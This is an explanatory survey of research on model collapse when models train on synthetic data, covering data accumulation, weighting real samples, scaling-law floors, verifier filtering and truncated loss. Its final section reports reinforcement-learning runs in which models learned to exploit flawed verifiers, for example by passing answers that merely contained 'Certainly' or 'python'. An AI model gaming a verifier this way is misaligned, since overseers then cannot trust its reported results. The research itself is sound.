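Growing the dataset slightly faster than linearly technically prevents collapse, but the error still rises more than elevenfold. Doubling the dataset every generation keeps half the value of the original data, so a loop that began with 10,000 real points stays as accurate as a model trained on 5,000. That is far better than including one outside point per generation when each dataset replaces the last and the size stays constant, but the doubling soon becomes impossible to sustain.

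Datasets must grow faster when the estimates are biased. If the bias shrinks only as the inverse square root of the sample size, for instance, the datasets must grow faster than t², where t is the generation number, to keep the total bias finite.

### When the real share shrinks towards zero

A loop that keeps its old data and also receives new real data can do better, since its error can fall to zero. Turgeman and Tirer found the exact condition for bell curves. In their set-up, every generation adds a batch of mixed data to the pool, and the model trains on the whole pool without knowing which samples are real. Let r_t be the expected real share of the batch and b_t/N_t the batch's share of the enlarged pool. The estimated distribution converges to the true one if and only if

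r₁·b₁/N₁ + r₂·b₂/N₂ + r₃·b₃/N₃ + … = ∞

Each new batch reduces the inherited error only by the fraction of the pool that is new real data, because the synthetic samples, on average, repeat the current model's error. If these fractions add up to a finite number over infinitely many batches, part of the first model's error never disappears.

With batches of constant size, b_t/N_t is roughly 1/t, so any fixed real share above zero satisfies the condition, even 1%. The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, by contrast, required mostly real data. The share can also shrink towards zero if it does so as slowly as 1/ln t. A share of 1/√t shrinks too fast. The total number of real samples still grows without limit, but they arrive too late to correct a pool that is already very large.

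The error shrinks at a rate that depends on α, the synthetic share of each batch. When α is below one half, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with real data alone. When α is above one half, it falls more slowly, as N^(−2(1−α)).

| Synthetic share of each batch | Growth of the pool needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
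| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

The error can also rise before it falls. In simulations that began with 20 real samples and added batches of ten, the error first rose by 25% at a synthetic share of 90%, and by 62% at 99%. In practice, the loop at 99% is hardly better than one without new real data, although only the loop without new real data fails the condition.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. Its FID stayed better than at the start when every batch included some new real images, and never improved when none did. But when most of the new images were synthetic, the FID stopped improving after a while, which the theorem does not predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

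Knowing which samples are real would make the estimate much more accurate. In the simulated setting, if 90% of the samples gathered are synthetic, a pool of a million contains about 100,000 real ones. Treating all the samples alike gives an estimate only about as accurate as one from a hundred real samples.

### How much weight real data should get

Suppose that developers can tell the two kinds apart but cannot keep old data, perhaps because privacy law makes them delete it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* works out the best weights for this case. Each generation has new real samples and synthetic samples from the latest model, and k is the number of real samples divided by the number of synthetic ones. If the weight stays constant over time, the long-run error of an estimated mean is lowest when the real data together have the weight

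w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

The error is then w times the error from using the new real samples alone. The table applies the formula to 100 new real samples per generation and compares the result with that of giving every sample equal weight.

| Synthetic samples per generation | Best weight for the real data | Equivalent number of real samples, best weight | Same, every sample weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
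| 100 | 62% | 162 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 27% | 370 | 191 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,051 | 199 |

In the middle row, the previous model is as accurate as an estimate from 370 real samples. Its 1,000 synthetic samples add noise, so together they are worth only 270 real ones. The 100 new real samples should therefore get 100/(100 + 270) of the weight, or 27%. Equal weighting gives them only 9%, because it treats each synthetic sample as if it carried as much new information as a real one. The rule that the value of fresh data can at most double applies only to equal weighting.

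These gains depend on old data being discarded. The real samples from eleven generations, used alone, would give better results than any row of the table. With 1,000 synthetic samples, giving real data less than about 0.1% of the weight also makes the expected squared error of the variance grow without limit, though the error of the mean stays finite.

With equal numbers of real and synthetic samples, the best weight on the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, found the same number for linear regression with more parameters than examples. In each generation, every input receives one new real label and one synthetic label, and the model fits their weighted average exactly. If the weight can change over time, the best sequence starts at 2/3, 5/8 and 13/21 and soon settles at 0.618.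 This weighting reduces the error from noisy labels by 38%, but it does not reduce the error that comes from having too few examples to determine the rule.

The golden ratio does not apply in every case, however. Ridge regression adds a penalty that shrinks the fitted coefficients. In the cases that Garg and colleagues analysed, the best weight on real data lies between one half and one, and it approaches one as the penalty grows. This is probably because labels from an already shrunken model would pass the shrinkage on to the next model.

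The benefit also disappears without fresh labels. If every generation reuses the original real labels, the best weight for synthetic labels is zero, and giving the real labels a weight of 0.618 raises the noise error by 17%. In another version, the inputs change, only some receive real labels, and the model trains on all the data together. Collapse is then unavoidable for some ratios of model weights to training examples.

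### The limits of treating every sample alike

Most training uses empirical risk minimisation, which minimises the average error over the whole dataset. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this method cannot distinguish real examples from synthetic ones. For estimating a mean, they found the same change of speed at a synthetic share of one half. They also proved that when the share is high enough, giving extra weight to the first, fully real batch works better than weighting all batches equally.

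Classification can fail completely. Suppose one kind of input appears on average once in n examples. A first dataset of n examples has about a 37% chance of lacking it, in which case the model must guess its label. If the guess is wrong, the model's later labels for this input are also wrong, and they accumulate in the dataset alongside the real ones. Empirical risk minimisation picks the majority label. If the model supplies a share α of new labels, with α above one half, the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones forever with a probability of at least 2α − 1. This lower bound is 20% when 60% of new labels are synthetic and 80% when 90% are.

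The bell curve avoids this problem because an average gives real samples some influence even when they are a small minority, whereas a majority vote ignores them. Adding more data with the same mix of real and generated samples does not help, and rare inputs are the ones at risk.

Amin and colleagues also built a method that learns correctly at any synthetic share α below 100%. It compares each new label with the label the previous model would have given. If the two differ, the new label must be real, so the disagreements reveal where the model is wrong. The method then learns to recognise those inputs and corrects the model's labels for them. Its error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√((1 − α)N) for N new examples, apart from logarithmic factors. At a synthetic share of 99%, it therefore needs about a hundred times as many examples as with entirely real data to guarantee the same error.

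The proof assumes that real labels contain no mistakes and that the learner knows what share of the data is synthetic and can query the previous model. It also ignores how much computation the method needs. The method would not transfer easily to text. A classifier gives each input one definite label, but a language model could have written almost any sentence, so the text of a single document rarely proves that a person wrote it.

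## What synthetic data does to scaling laws

Scaling laws assume that new training data are as informative as the old. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied the case where new data come from a model that has lost part of the tail of the data distribution. It showed that a simple learner's error falls at first and then levels off, however much more of that model's output is added. *Strong Model Collapse*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, argued that more data can stop helping even when only one in a thousand training examples is synthetic.

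### A learner that only memorises

Suppose the data consist of items, such as facts or skills, each with one correct answer. The i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law of this kind, and a larger β makes the rare items rarer. The learner remembers the answer to every item in its training data and fails on all the others, so its test error is the probability that an item drawn from the real distribution never appeared in its training data.

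Leaving out constant factors, the error follows in three steps:

1. In T real samples, an item with frequency p appears T·p times on average. The learner has therefore probably seen every item with a frequency above 1/T, which means every item up to about rank T^(1/β).
2. The items beyond any rank r together make up about r^(−(β−1)) of the real distribution. With r = T^(1/β), the error is T^(−(β−1)/β).
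3. If a generator supplies the samples and never produces anything beyond rank k, the learner also fails on all of those items, however many samples it sees. They add k^(−(β−1)) to the error.

The result is

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

The first term is the ordinary scaling law, which shrinks as T grows. The second is a floor that dominates once T exceeds about k^β.

Decoding can set the cutoff k, since top-k and nucleus sampling discard unlikely outputs. But a generator that samples faithfully also has a cutoff, because it can't reproduce items missing from its training data. If it trained on T₀ real samples, k is about T₀^(1/β). The floor is then T₀^(−(β−1)/β), the same as the error of a learner trained directly on those samples.

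### A generator trained on a million samples

Most of the paper's simulations set β to 3/2. At that value, items near rank 5,000 appear about once in a million real samples, and most items far beyond that rank don't appear at all. A generator that reproduces the frequencies in those samples never produces the missing items, which account for 0.94% of the real distribution.

Adding up each item's chance of being absent shows that T samples from this generator are equivalent to T₀ · (1 − e^(−T/T₀)) real ones, a number that never exceeds T₀. The table gives the resulting errors. In its last column, 2% of the training data are real samples that the generator did not see.

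| Training samples | All real | All from the generator | 98% from the generator, 2% real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.03% | 2.06% | 2.06% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 1.10% | 1.09% |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 0.94% | 0.89% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 0.94% | 0.65% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.94% | 0.34% |

Synthetic and real data are almost equally useful at 100,000 samples, but beyond ten million, adding more synthetic data has no visible effect on the error. A small trial would therefore not reveal this limit. Halving the remaining error would require a generator trained on eight million real samples.

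Low-temperature sampling makes the tail steeper without cutting it off, raising β to β′ = β/τ, where τ is the temperature. The error keeps falling, but more slowly, as T^(−(β−1)/β′). At a temperature of 0.9, a tenfold reduction in error takes about 2,150 times as much data, compared with 1,000 times for real data. The paper's main text wrongly gives β′ as smaller than β, associates the narrowing with temperatures above 1, and describes a larger β as a longer tail. A smaller β′ would make rare items more common in the training data, and the error would fall faster. The formula itself is correct, and an appendix covers the case where β′ is larger.

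Dohmatob and colleagues also extend the law to a chain of n generators, each trained on T₀ samples from the one before, and multiply the floor by n. This overestimates the floor when sampling is the only source of loss, because the items that survive several rounds tend to be common ones, so later rounds lose less. Using the recursion Suresh and colleagues derived for the counting model, the floor in this example rises from 0.94% after one generator to 1.69% after ten, an increase of 1.8 times rather than ten. Growth proportional to n is more plausible when decoding removes a fixed share of the distribution in every round.

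### Adding real data

When a share π of the training samples is real, the floor is temporary. The error levels off once T reaches about k^β and starts to fall again at about k^β/π. After that, it is roughly (πT)^(−(β−1)/β), the same as for a learner trained only on the real samples. Dohmatob and colleagues call this delayed improvement "grokking", a term for sudden progress after a long plateau.

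In the worked example, the plateau would run from one million to 50 million samples. It ends when the mixture contains a million real samples, as many as the generator was trained on. The table shows a gentler slope than the theorem suggests because this generator loses rare items gradually rather than at a sharp cutoff in rank. By a billion samples, the synthetic data hardly matter. The 20 million real samples alone would give an error of 0.35%, and adding the 980 million synthetic samples lowers it to 0.34%.

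A developer could also try to buy only the missing tail. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that the purchased data must begin almost exactly at the cutoff k to restore the original scaling law. Data from deeper in the tail, which they call "worthless", don't restore it but can still reduce the error. If the purchased data begin at rank 2k and β = 3/2, enough of them will remove 71% of the error floor. The remaining 29% comes from the items between k and 2k, which the learner still misses.

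### Greatest common divisors

The team tested the theory by training transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers up to a million. The task naturally follows a power law, because the chance that two random numbers have a GCD of k is proportional to 1/k². The networks learn GCDs in bursts, like separate skills. When a network has not learned a GCD, it answers with the largest one it has learned that divides the true answer. In base 10, for example, it gives 10 for 210 and 140, whose GCD is 70.

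The team trained a generator on 300 million correct examples and used its answers, including the wrong ones, to train new networks. The table shows how many of the GCDs up to 100 the new networks had learned after a billion examples. The base in which the numbers are written affects which GCDs are easy, so the team tried six bases.

| Base | Trained on the generator's answers | Trained on correct answers |
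|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 31 |
| 420 | 38 | 40 |
| 1000 | 22 | 33 |
| 2017 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16 | 32 |
| 4913 | 17 | 31 |

In every base, the networks trained on the generator's answers stopped improving once they matched the generator's score. Early in training, though, they were often ahead of the networks trained on correct answers. In base 1000, they had learned 22 GCDs after 60 million examples, while the networks with correct answers had learned 13. According to the team, the generator had smoothed away the hard cases, which gave the new networks a cleaner signal.

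Mixing the generator's answers with correct ones delayed learning, as predicted. In base 1000, the networks typically needed 465 million examples to learn a GCD that the generator did not know when all the answers were correct. They needed 560 million when 9% of the answers came from the generator, 790 million at 27%, and 1.31 billion at 50%, where only two of ten runs succeeded. In base 4913 the pattern was less regular, and the networks learned faster from the 9% mixture than from purely correct data.

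No run succeeded at 73% in any of the three bases tested. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that these runs were still on the plateau when the computing budget ran out, at about three billion examples. Another explanation is that they would never have succeeded. The theorem assumes that a generator gives no answer for items it has lost, but this generator gave wrong answers. At 73%, the wrong answer is the most common one for every GCD that the generator hasn't learned, so a network that picks the most likely answer would keep giving it. Amin and colleagues' result on majority labels describes the same failure.

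### Fine-tuning Llama 2

The language-model test used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 2.2 million passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Given the first 96 tokens of each passage, the model generated the next 32, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy on those 32. The first synthetic dataset had limited value for training, and the second was much less useful. When the team mixed in a random 2% of the original data at every stage, the degradation was far smaller, and the loss curve flattened before falling again.

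The set-up of this test limits its conclusions in two ways. The team generated all the text with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9, so the loss of scaling reflects these settings as well as anything the models failed to learn. The fine-tuning adjusted only 0.062% of the parameters in a model already trained on trillions of tokens, so pretraining on such text might give different results.

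The theorem also doesn't cover the recovery with 2% real data, because it requires one correct answer per item, while most text can continue in many ways. A language model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data learns the mixture's probabilities, so its error can't fall below a floor that depends on how far those probabilities differ from the real ones. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge this. In their simulation, where each token depends only on the one before it, the error eventually rose as they added more synthetic samples to a fixed set of 10,000 real ones.

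### A floor that real data do not remove

*Strong Model Collapse* examines this kind of floor in linear regression. As in the proof for accumulation, there are d inputs and noise of variance σ². Real outputs follow the rule x·w. A share s of the n training examples is synthetic, with outputs that follow x·(w + δ), where δ is the generator's error. The quality gap c² is the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. The model fits all n examples by least squares, treating real and synthetic ones alike, and is tested only on real data.

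With unlimited data, the noise averages out and the fit settles on a weighted average of the two rules:

(1 − s)·w + s·(w + δ) = w + s·δ

The fitted rule is therefore off by s·δ, which gives an error of s²c². When n is large but finite, the full error is about

error ≈ (σ² + s(1 − s)c²) · d/n + s²c²

The paper's shortened formula omits the term s(1 − s)c², which does not affect the floor. The first part shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second part, the floor, shrinks only if the synthetic share or the quality gap does. Unlike the floor for the memorising learner, this one remains even if 99.9% of the data are real.

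The first version of the paper gave 1% as an example of a synthetic share that can cause collapse, and the conference version gives 0.1%. Any fixed share above zero creates a floor, so neither figure is a threshold. But the floor grows with the square of the share, so 0.1% synthetic data produces a floor of only a millionth of c². The table shows the number of examples per input at which the floor equals the ordinary error, σ²d/n.

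| Synthetic share | If c² equals σ² | If c² is a hundredth of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 100 million |

The paper also tested GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on BabiStories, a recreation of TinyStories written by another language model. Synthetic shares ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Even moderate shares slowed the fall in test loss, but the paper only predicts a plateau, or at least much slower improvement, at larger scales. These runs therefore support the claim that synthetic data make additional training data less useful, but they do not show that a 0.1% share stops the gains in a language model.

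### Weighting and relabelling

If developers know which examples are synthetic, they can give them less weight. With a total weight of α on the synthetic data, the floor falls to α²c², and the best α approaches zero as real data accumulate. At the best weight, the most that any quantity of synthetic data can be worth is

σ²d/c²

real examples. This leads back to the limit in the worked example. If the generator is itself a regression fitted to T₀ real examples, its quality gap is about σ²d/T₀, so its output is worth at most T₀ real examples.

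Another remedy in *Strong Model Collapse* is to fit a model to the mix of real and synthetic data, relabel the synthetic examples with that model, and repeat. Each round multiplies the quality gap by s², where s is the synthetic share of the data, apart from new noise. When half the data are synthetic, five rounds reduce the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. This restores the original scaling law, but in simulations the method consistently did worse than training on the real half alone.

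That conflicts with the paper's formula, which gives a final error of 1.33·σ²d/n, compared with 2·σ²d/n for the real half alone. The formula probably assumes new real examples in every round. If the same ones return each time, relabelling can at best restore the accuracy the model would get from those examples alone.

### Model size

A larger model might be less affected by flawed data, or it might learn the flaws more precisely. *Strong Model Collapse* studies this with a model that computes m fixed random combinations of its inputs and learns only how to weight them, so m represents the model's size. When m equals n, the number of training examples, the model has just enough weights to fit every example exactly. This point is called the interpolation threshold.

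When synthetic data is much worse than real data, increasing model size worsens the damage up to a threshold. Beyond it, further increases may reduce the damage but cannot eliminate it. In simulations with 500 examples, the largest models did best when the synthetic examples were few and of high quality. Medium-sized models did best when the synthetic data was poor, and the smallest models never did best.

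GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories followed a similar pattern. Up to about 10 billion tokens, the largest model, with 24 layers, had a lower test loss than the 12-layer one. Beyond about 30 billion, the smaller models did better. According to the paper, this is a shift from the regime where increasing model size improves performance to the one where it reduces it.

Ordinary overfitting could also explain the shift. The synthetic dataset was ten times the size of BabiStories, probably about five billion tokens if BabiStories is as long as TinyStories. At that size, the models would have seen each story several times before the order changed. The paper reports no matching runs on real stories, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the data being synthetic.

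### Objections to the 0.1% claim

*Strong Model Collapse* compares training on n examples, some real and some synthetic, with training on n real examples. But a developer who can't get more real data has to choose between using the real examples alone and adding synthetic ones. In the regression model, adding them lowers the error as long as s·c² is smaller than the error from the real data alone. If a tenth of the data would be synthetic and c² is a hundredth of σ², adding them helps until there are about 1,000 real examples per input. Synthetic data can therefore help when real data are scarce. If both kinds of data keep growing in the same proportion, the developer would eventually do better to delete the synthetic examples, because the error from the real data alone goes to zero and the error floor from the mixture doesn't.

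Schaeffer and colleagues object to the claim that the synthetic share must vanish. They cite the proofs that error stays bounded when data accumulates, even though the real share goes to zero. These proofs rule out a runaway decline, but they don't contradict the theorem, because a bounded error can still fail to improve as the loop adds data. Schaeffer and colleagues also concede that synthetic data may alter real scaling laws, perhaps while easing a shortage of data.

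Large training runs provide the strongest evidence that the limit may be far away. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, in a single round of training, mixing rephrased web text with natural text did not degrade performance at foreseeable scales. But textbook-style synthetic text often made models worse, even when most of the data were natural. This fits the idea of a quality gap, since a rephrased document takes its content from a real one, while the content of a textbook written from scratch comes from the generator.

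These runs disprove the claim that any synthetic data must cause visible harm in practice. They can't disprove a theorem about unlimited data, because the loss may have a floor below the values they reached. *Demystifying Synthetic Data* also describes the GPT-2 runs as a case of collapse at 1%, which is more than those runs established.

The theorem also assumes that the quality gap stays the same as the dataset grows. If developers train better generators or filter out bad examples, the gap shrinks and the floor falls with it. To keep the original rate of improvement at a fixed synthetic share, c² must shrink at least as fast as 1/n, so ten times as much data requires a gap ten times smaller. The regression model has only one generator. If the synthetic data came equally from ten generators with unrelated errors, the floor would be a tenth as high. Models trained on much the same web text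 probably share many of their errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

This objection is therefore the most successful, but only to the extent that generators improve. The light filtering in the GPT-2 experiment, which removed stories with unwanted symbols and similar defects, would not catch a fluent story with the wrong distribution of events. A filter that recognises wrong answers could help much more, depending on how reliable it is.

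### What a forecast can miss

A floor is hard to detect in the small runs from which forecasters extrapolate. If 1% of the data in a regression are synthetic and c² equals σ², the floor adds only a tenth to the ordinary error at 1,000 examples per input, and the results look almost like a clean power law. A forecaster who extrapolated them to 100,000 examples per input would expect the error to fall a hundredfold. The actual error would be about 11 times σ²d/n, because nearly all of it would be floor.

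The usual scaling formula for language models has a similar weakness, since its D counts tokens regardless of their source. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the data term is 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens. If a developer trained a generator on those tokens and added 150 trillion tokens of its output, the formula would give a data term of 0.013. If the output adds nothing to the generator's training data, as in the memorising learner, the term should stay at about 0.032.

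Neither figure is a reliable prediction for an actual model. A language model doesn't extract everything from its data in one pass, so rewritten text may help it learn more from the same sources, and a checking process can add information that the generator lacked. But forecasters who treat all 165 trillion tokens as equivalent are assuming that these gains make each synthetic token as useful as a real one. To justify that, they would have to measure how real and synthetic tokens each affect the loss, and show that the synthetic ones keep their value as the dataset grows.

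## Checking generated data before training on it

Developers can use a verifier to discard bad outputs before the next model trains on them. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects generated data, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. If the verifier has information the generator lacks, its decisions add outside information to the loop. Each decision provides at most one bit, but a verifier that costs little to run can check millions of outputs.

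### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose that 60 of every 100 outputs are correct, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 correct outputs and 8 wrong ones, so the kept set is 54/62, or 87%, correct. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of being correct after filtering = odds before · φ/ψ

where φ is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts and ψ is the share of wrong ones. In the example, the odds rise from 1.5 to 6.75. The table shows how much of the kept set is correct for other verifiers and generators.

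| Verifier accepts | 60% of outputs correct | 10% correct | 1% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of correct, no wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% of correct, 5% of wrong | 96% | 67% | 15% |
| 90% of correct, 20% of wrong | 87% | 33% | 4% |
| 90% of correct, 50% of wrong | 73% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% of correct, 90% of wrong | 60% | 10% | 1% |

A verifier that works well on easy tasks can therefore pass mostly wrong answers on hard ones, where the generator is rarely right.

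The result also depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Suppose 30 of the 40 wrong outputs contain an error the verifier also makes, and it accepts 90% of these. It then keeps 27 of them and 2 of the other 10, so only 65% of the outputs it keeps are correct. A developer who tested the verifier on another model's mistakes might miss this problem.

Shared errors also stop repeated filtering from working. If the next model reproduces the kept set exactly and the verifier's mistakes are random, a second round of filtering raises accuracy from 87% to 97%, and a third raises it to 99%. But if the verifier always judges the same answer the same way, everything that passed once passes again, and accuracy stays at 87%.

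### A threshold for classifiers

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a classifier trains on examples with one of two labels. The generator gets a share p of the labels wrong, and a verifier filters them. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if p is below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. At the threshold, the kept set contains equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%. With the verifier from the first example, it is 82%, so a generator that is wrong four times out of five could still train a perfect classifier.

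This works because the classifier learns the majority label. A language model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would still be wrong 13% of the time after training on the 87% correct set. Yi, Liu and colleagues also object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) that the theory treats the generator's errors as random label noise, whereas real errors depend on the input.

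The sharp threshold disappears when data are limited. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, one weak verifier gave the best results with about 10,000 examples, and adding more made the classifier worse. With a perfect verifier, training on the checked data worked as well as training on clean data at every data size.

### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues then trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 symmetric matrices, which a computer can calculate exactly. When the model always took the most likely token, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the truth. With beam search, it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, and the best candidate was within 1% for 60.4% of the matrices. But the candidate with the highest probability under the model was that accurate for only 19.2% of the matrices, so the model's probabilities did not identify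 the good answers it could often produce.

New transformers then trained on up to 10 million of the generator's answers. Without verification, they did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as many examples as it had seen. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Other verifiers accepted every correct answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. With these, the new models overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting 54% of wrong answers.

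According to the paper, this is close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts. But an accuracy of 20.2% means an error rate of about 0.80, so verification seems to have worked better than predicted, possibly because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, while the theory has only one wrong label, which can win a majority.

The second experiment used 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 12.5% of them and had it summarise all the articles. It then fine-tuned new copies of Llama 2 on 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the generated summaries, chosen in one of four ways. The team scored summaries with Rouge-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with the human one.

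- Random selection gave a worse model than the generator when the amount of training data was the same, and nearly matched it with more data.
- Selection by Rouge-1 score, using the human summaries, gave the best results. The top 12.5% of generated summaries produced a better model than all the human-written ones did.
- Selection by the generator's own confidence also produced a model that beat the generator.
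- Selection by a fine-tuned Llama 3 did about as well as random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator.

The p* the team measured for each method predicted this ranking. Llama 3 writes better than Llama 2 but was not a better verifier here, and the researchers suggest that its judgements were poorly matched to the kind of text Llama 2 writes.

The same score selected the training summaries and graded the final model, which makes the win over human data less impressive. In both experiments, the best verifier already had the correct answers, so the developer could have trained on those directly. The results show that accept-or-reject decisions can convey a lot of information, but using them saves money only when checking an answer costs less than producing one.

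### Learning from a source that is usually wrong

When the generator can't solve a problem at all, filtering leaves nothing to train on. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, therefore add a second source of answers, which can be wrong most of the time. It might be a person, or a person correcting a model's drafts. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes k answers to every prompt.
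2. A verifier looks for a correct answer among them, and correct answers go into the training data.
3. The prompts with no correct answer go to the outside source, which answers at least a share β of them correctly. Its answers also go into the training data, with a small total weight α.
4. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

The procedure resembles boosting, a standard technique that combines many weak classifiers by concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Amin and colleagues proved that the final model answers a share 1 − ε of the prompts correctly, with high probability, after about

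T = ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, if k is at least (2 ln T + ln P)/β for P prompts. If the source is right 10% of the time, there are 10,000 prompts, the target is 99% and α is 0.01, this takes 74 rounds with 179 answers per prompt. That is about 130 million answers to generate and check, so the check has to be cheap.

The theorem also assumes a verifier that never makes a mistake. The outside source must answer a share β of any set of prompts correctly, even as the sets become harder because the model has solved the easy ones. If only one prompt is left, the source has to answer it correctly, so the theorem excludes problems that nobody involved can solve. In the experiments, using the outside answers for the hardest prompts improved performance.

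### When a model checks itself

Outside verification costs money, and some researchers have tried to do without it. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses models that filter their output by their own confidence. It shows that without this filtering, errors grow exponentially unless there is enough real data, and proves that self-verification can prevent collapse even when all the training data are synthetic.

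A model calculates its confidence from its own weights, so filtering by confidence can't give the next model any information about the world that the current one hasn't learned. It can remove some of the errors that random sampling adds, which is enough to keep a loop stable. If a model is better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, self-checking can also bring out knowledge that its ordinary output doesn't show. The eigenvalue model didn't have this advantage when it ranked its answers by probability.

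The summarisation model did improve by checking itself, but Feng and colleagues point out that it selected from human-written articles, eight times as many as the generator had trained on. The selection also favoured articles that were easy to summarise. For images, *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the less realistic synthetic pictures without human annotation, but the data being filtered also include real pictures.

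Keeping the most confident outputs has the same drawback as sampling at a low temperature, since unusual outputs are the first to go.

### Ignoring confident predictions

A training method published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* reduces how much models learn from text they can already predict easily. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reported in September that, with this method, the share of synthetic data in training could be more than 2.3 times as high before models collapsed. The preprint, *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), describes the method in detail.

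Truncated cross-entropy is a modified loss function that does not require labels showing which text is synthetic. It ignores every token to which the model already gave a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9, so the model learns only from less predictable tokens. A fine-tuned model assigns higher probabilities to its own text than to unseen human text, so the rule mostly skips synthetic tokens.

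Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, each with about a billion parameters, over six stages. The first stage used only human text. At each later stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the team added a same-sized batch of new human text, so the human-written share fell from 100% to about a sixth. The table gives the Llama model's accuracy on WikiText-2 at the first and last stages.

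| Test | First stage, ordinary loss | First stage, truncated | Last stage, ordinary loss | Last stage, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 75.1% | 76.8% | 63.3% | 63.6% |
| Common sense | 58.5% | 61.8% | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| Facts from the training text | 64.0% | 64.8% | 69.2% | 71.4% |

The truncated loss did better at both stages, but its advantage grew only on facts. Its advantage on grammar and common sense existed before any synthetic data was added, so it isn't evidence of resistance to collapse.

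The figure of 2.3 comes from a different measurement. The models rewrote the first batch of text at every stage, and the team counted the stages until accuracy on its facts fell below 75%. This happened between the first and second rewriting with ordinary training, and after three rewritings with the truncated loss. The ratio therefore compares numbers of rewritings and does not measure what share of a training set can safely be synthetic. The preprint's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times, without explaining the difference.

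The method is also sensitive to its threshold. In a simulation with a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variance, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. Like self-verification, the method adds no outside information, so it can only slow the loss of information the data once contained.

### Learning the verifier's mistakes

If an outside verifier has a consistent bias, models trained on the data it accepts will pick up that bias. Yi and colleagues studied this in linear regression, using a verifier that has an estimate of the true rule and accepts outputs that roughly agree with it. Filtering reduces random error at first, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's estimate. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast this happens but not the value the model converges to.

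Suppose the true value is 10, the first model's estimate is 7 and the verifier's belief centres on 11. With enough data per round, the estimate rises past 10 and settles at 11. The final error is 1, which is smaller than the original 3 but larger than it was when the estimate was near 10. If the first estimate had been 9.5, the loop would have made the model worse, increasing its error from 0.5 to 1.

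Filtering can still produce large early gains. Yi and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its final digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real ones, while the digits from an unfiltered loop degraded badly.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes checking generated data with a verifier as relocating collapse, because the loop converges to the verifier's errors instead of drifting with the generator's. Developers can measure a verifier's errors on difficult test cases, which makes the damage easier to estimate. But measuring them once before training may not be enough, because the generator can learn which wrong answers pass.

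*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model writes several answers to each question and training raises the probability of the answers that a verifier accepts. The team trained Qwen3 and OLMo3 models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier.

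| Error added to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

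When the verifier accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it passed rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. By then it accepted nearly every answer, which left the model little to learn from. The verifier started much higher in the filtering table, and training moved it to the bottom row.

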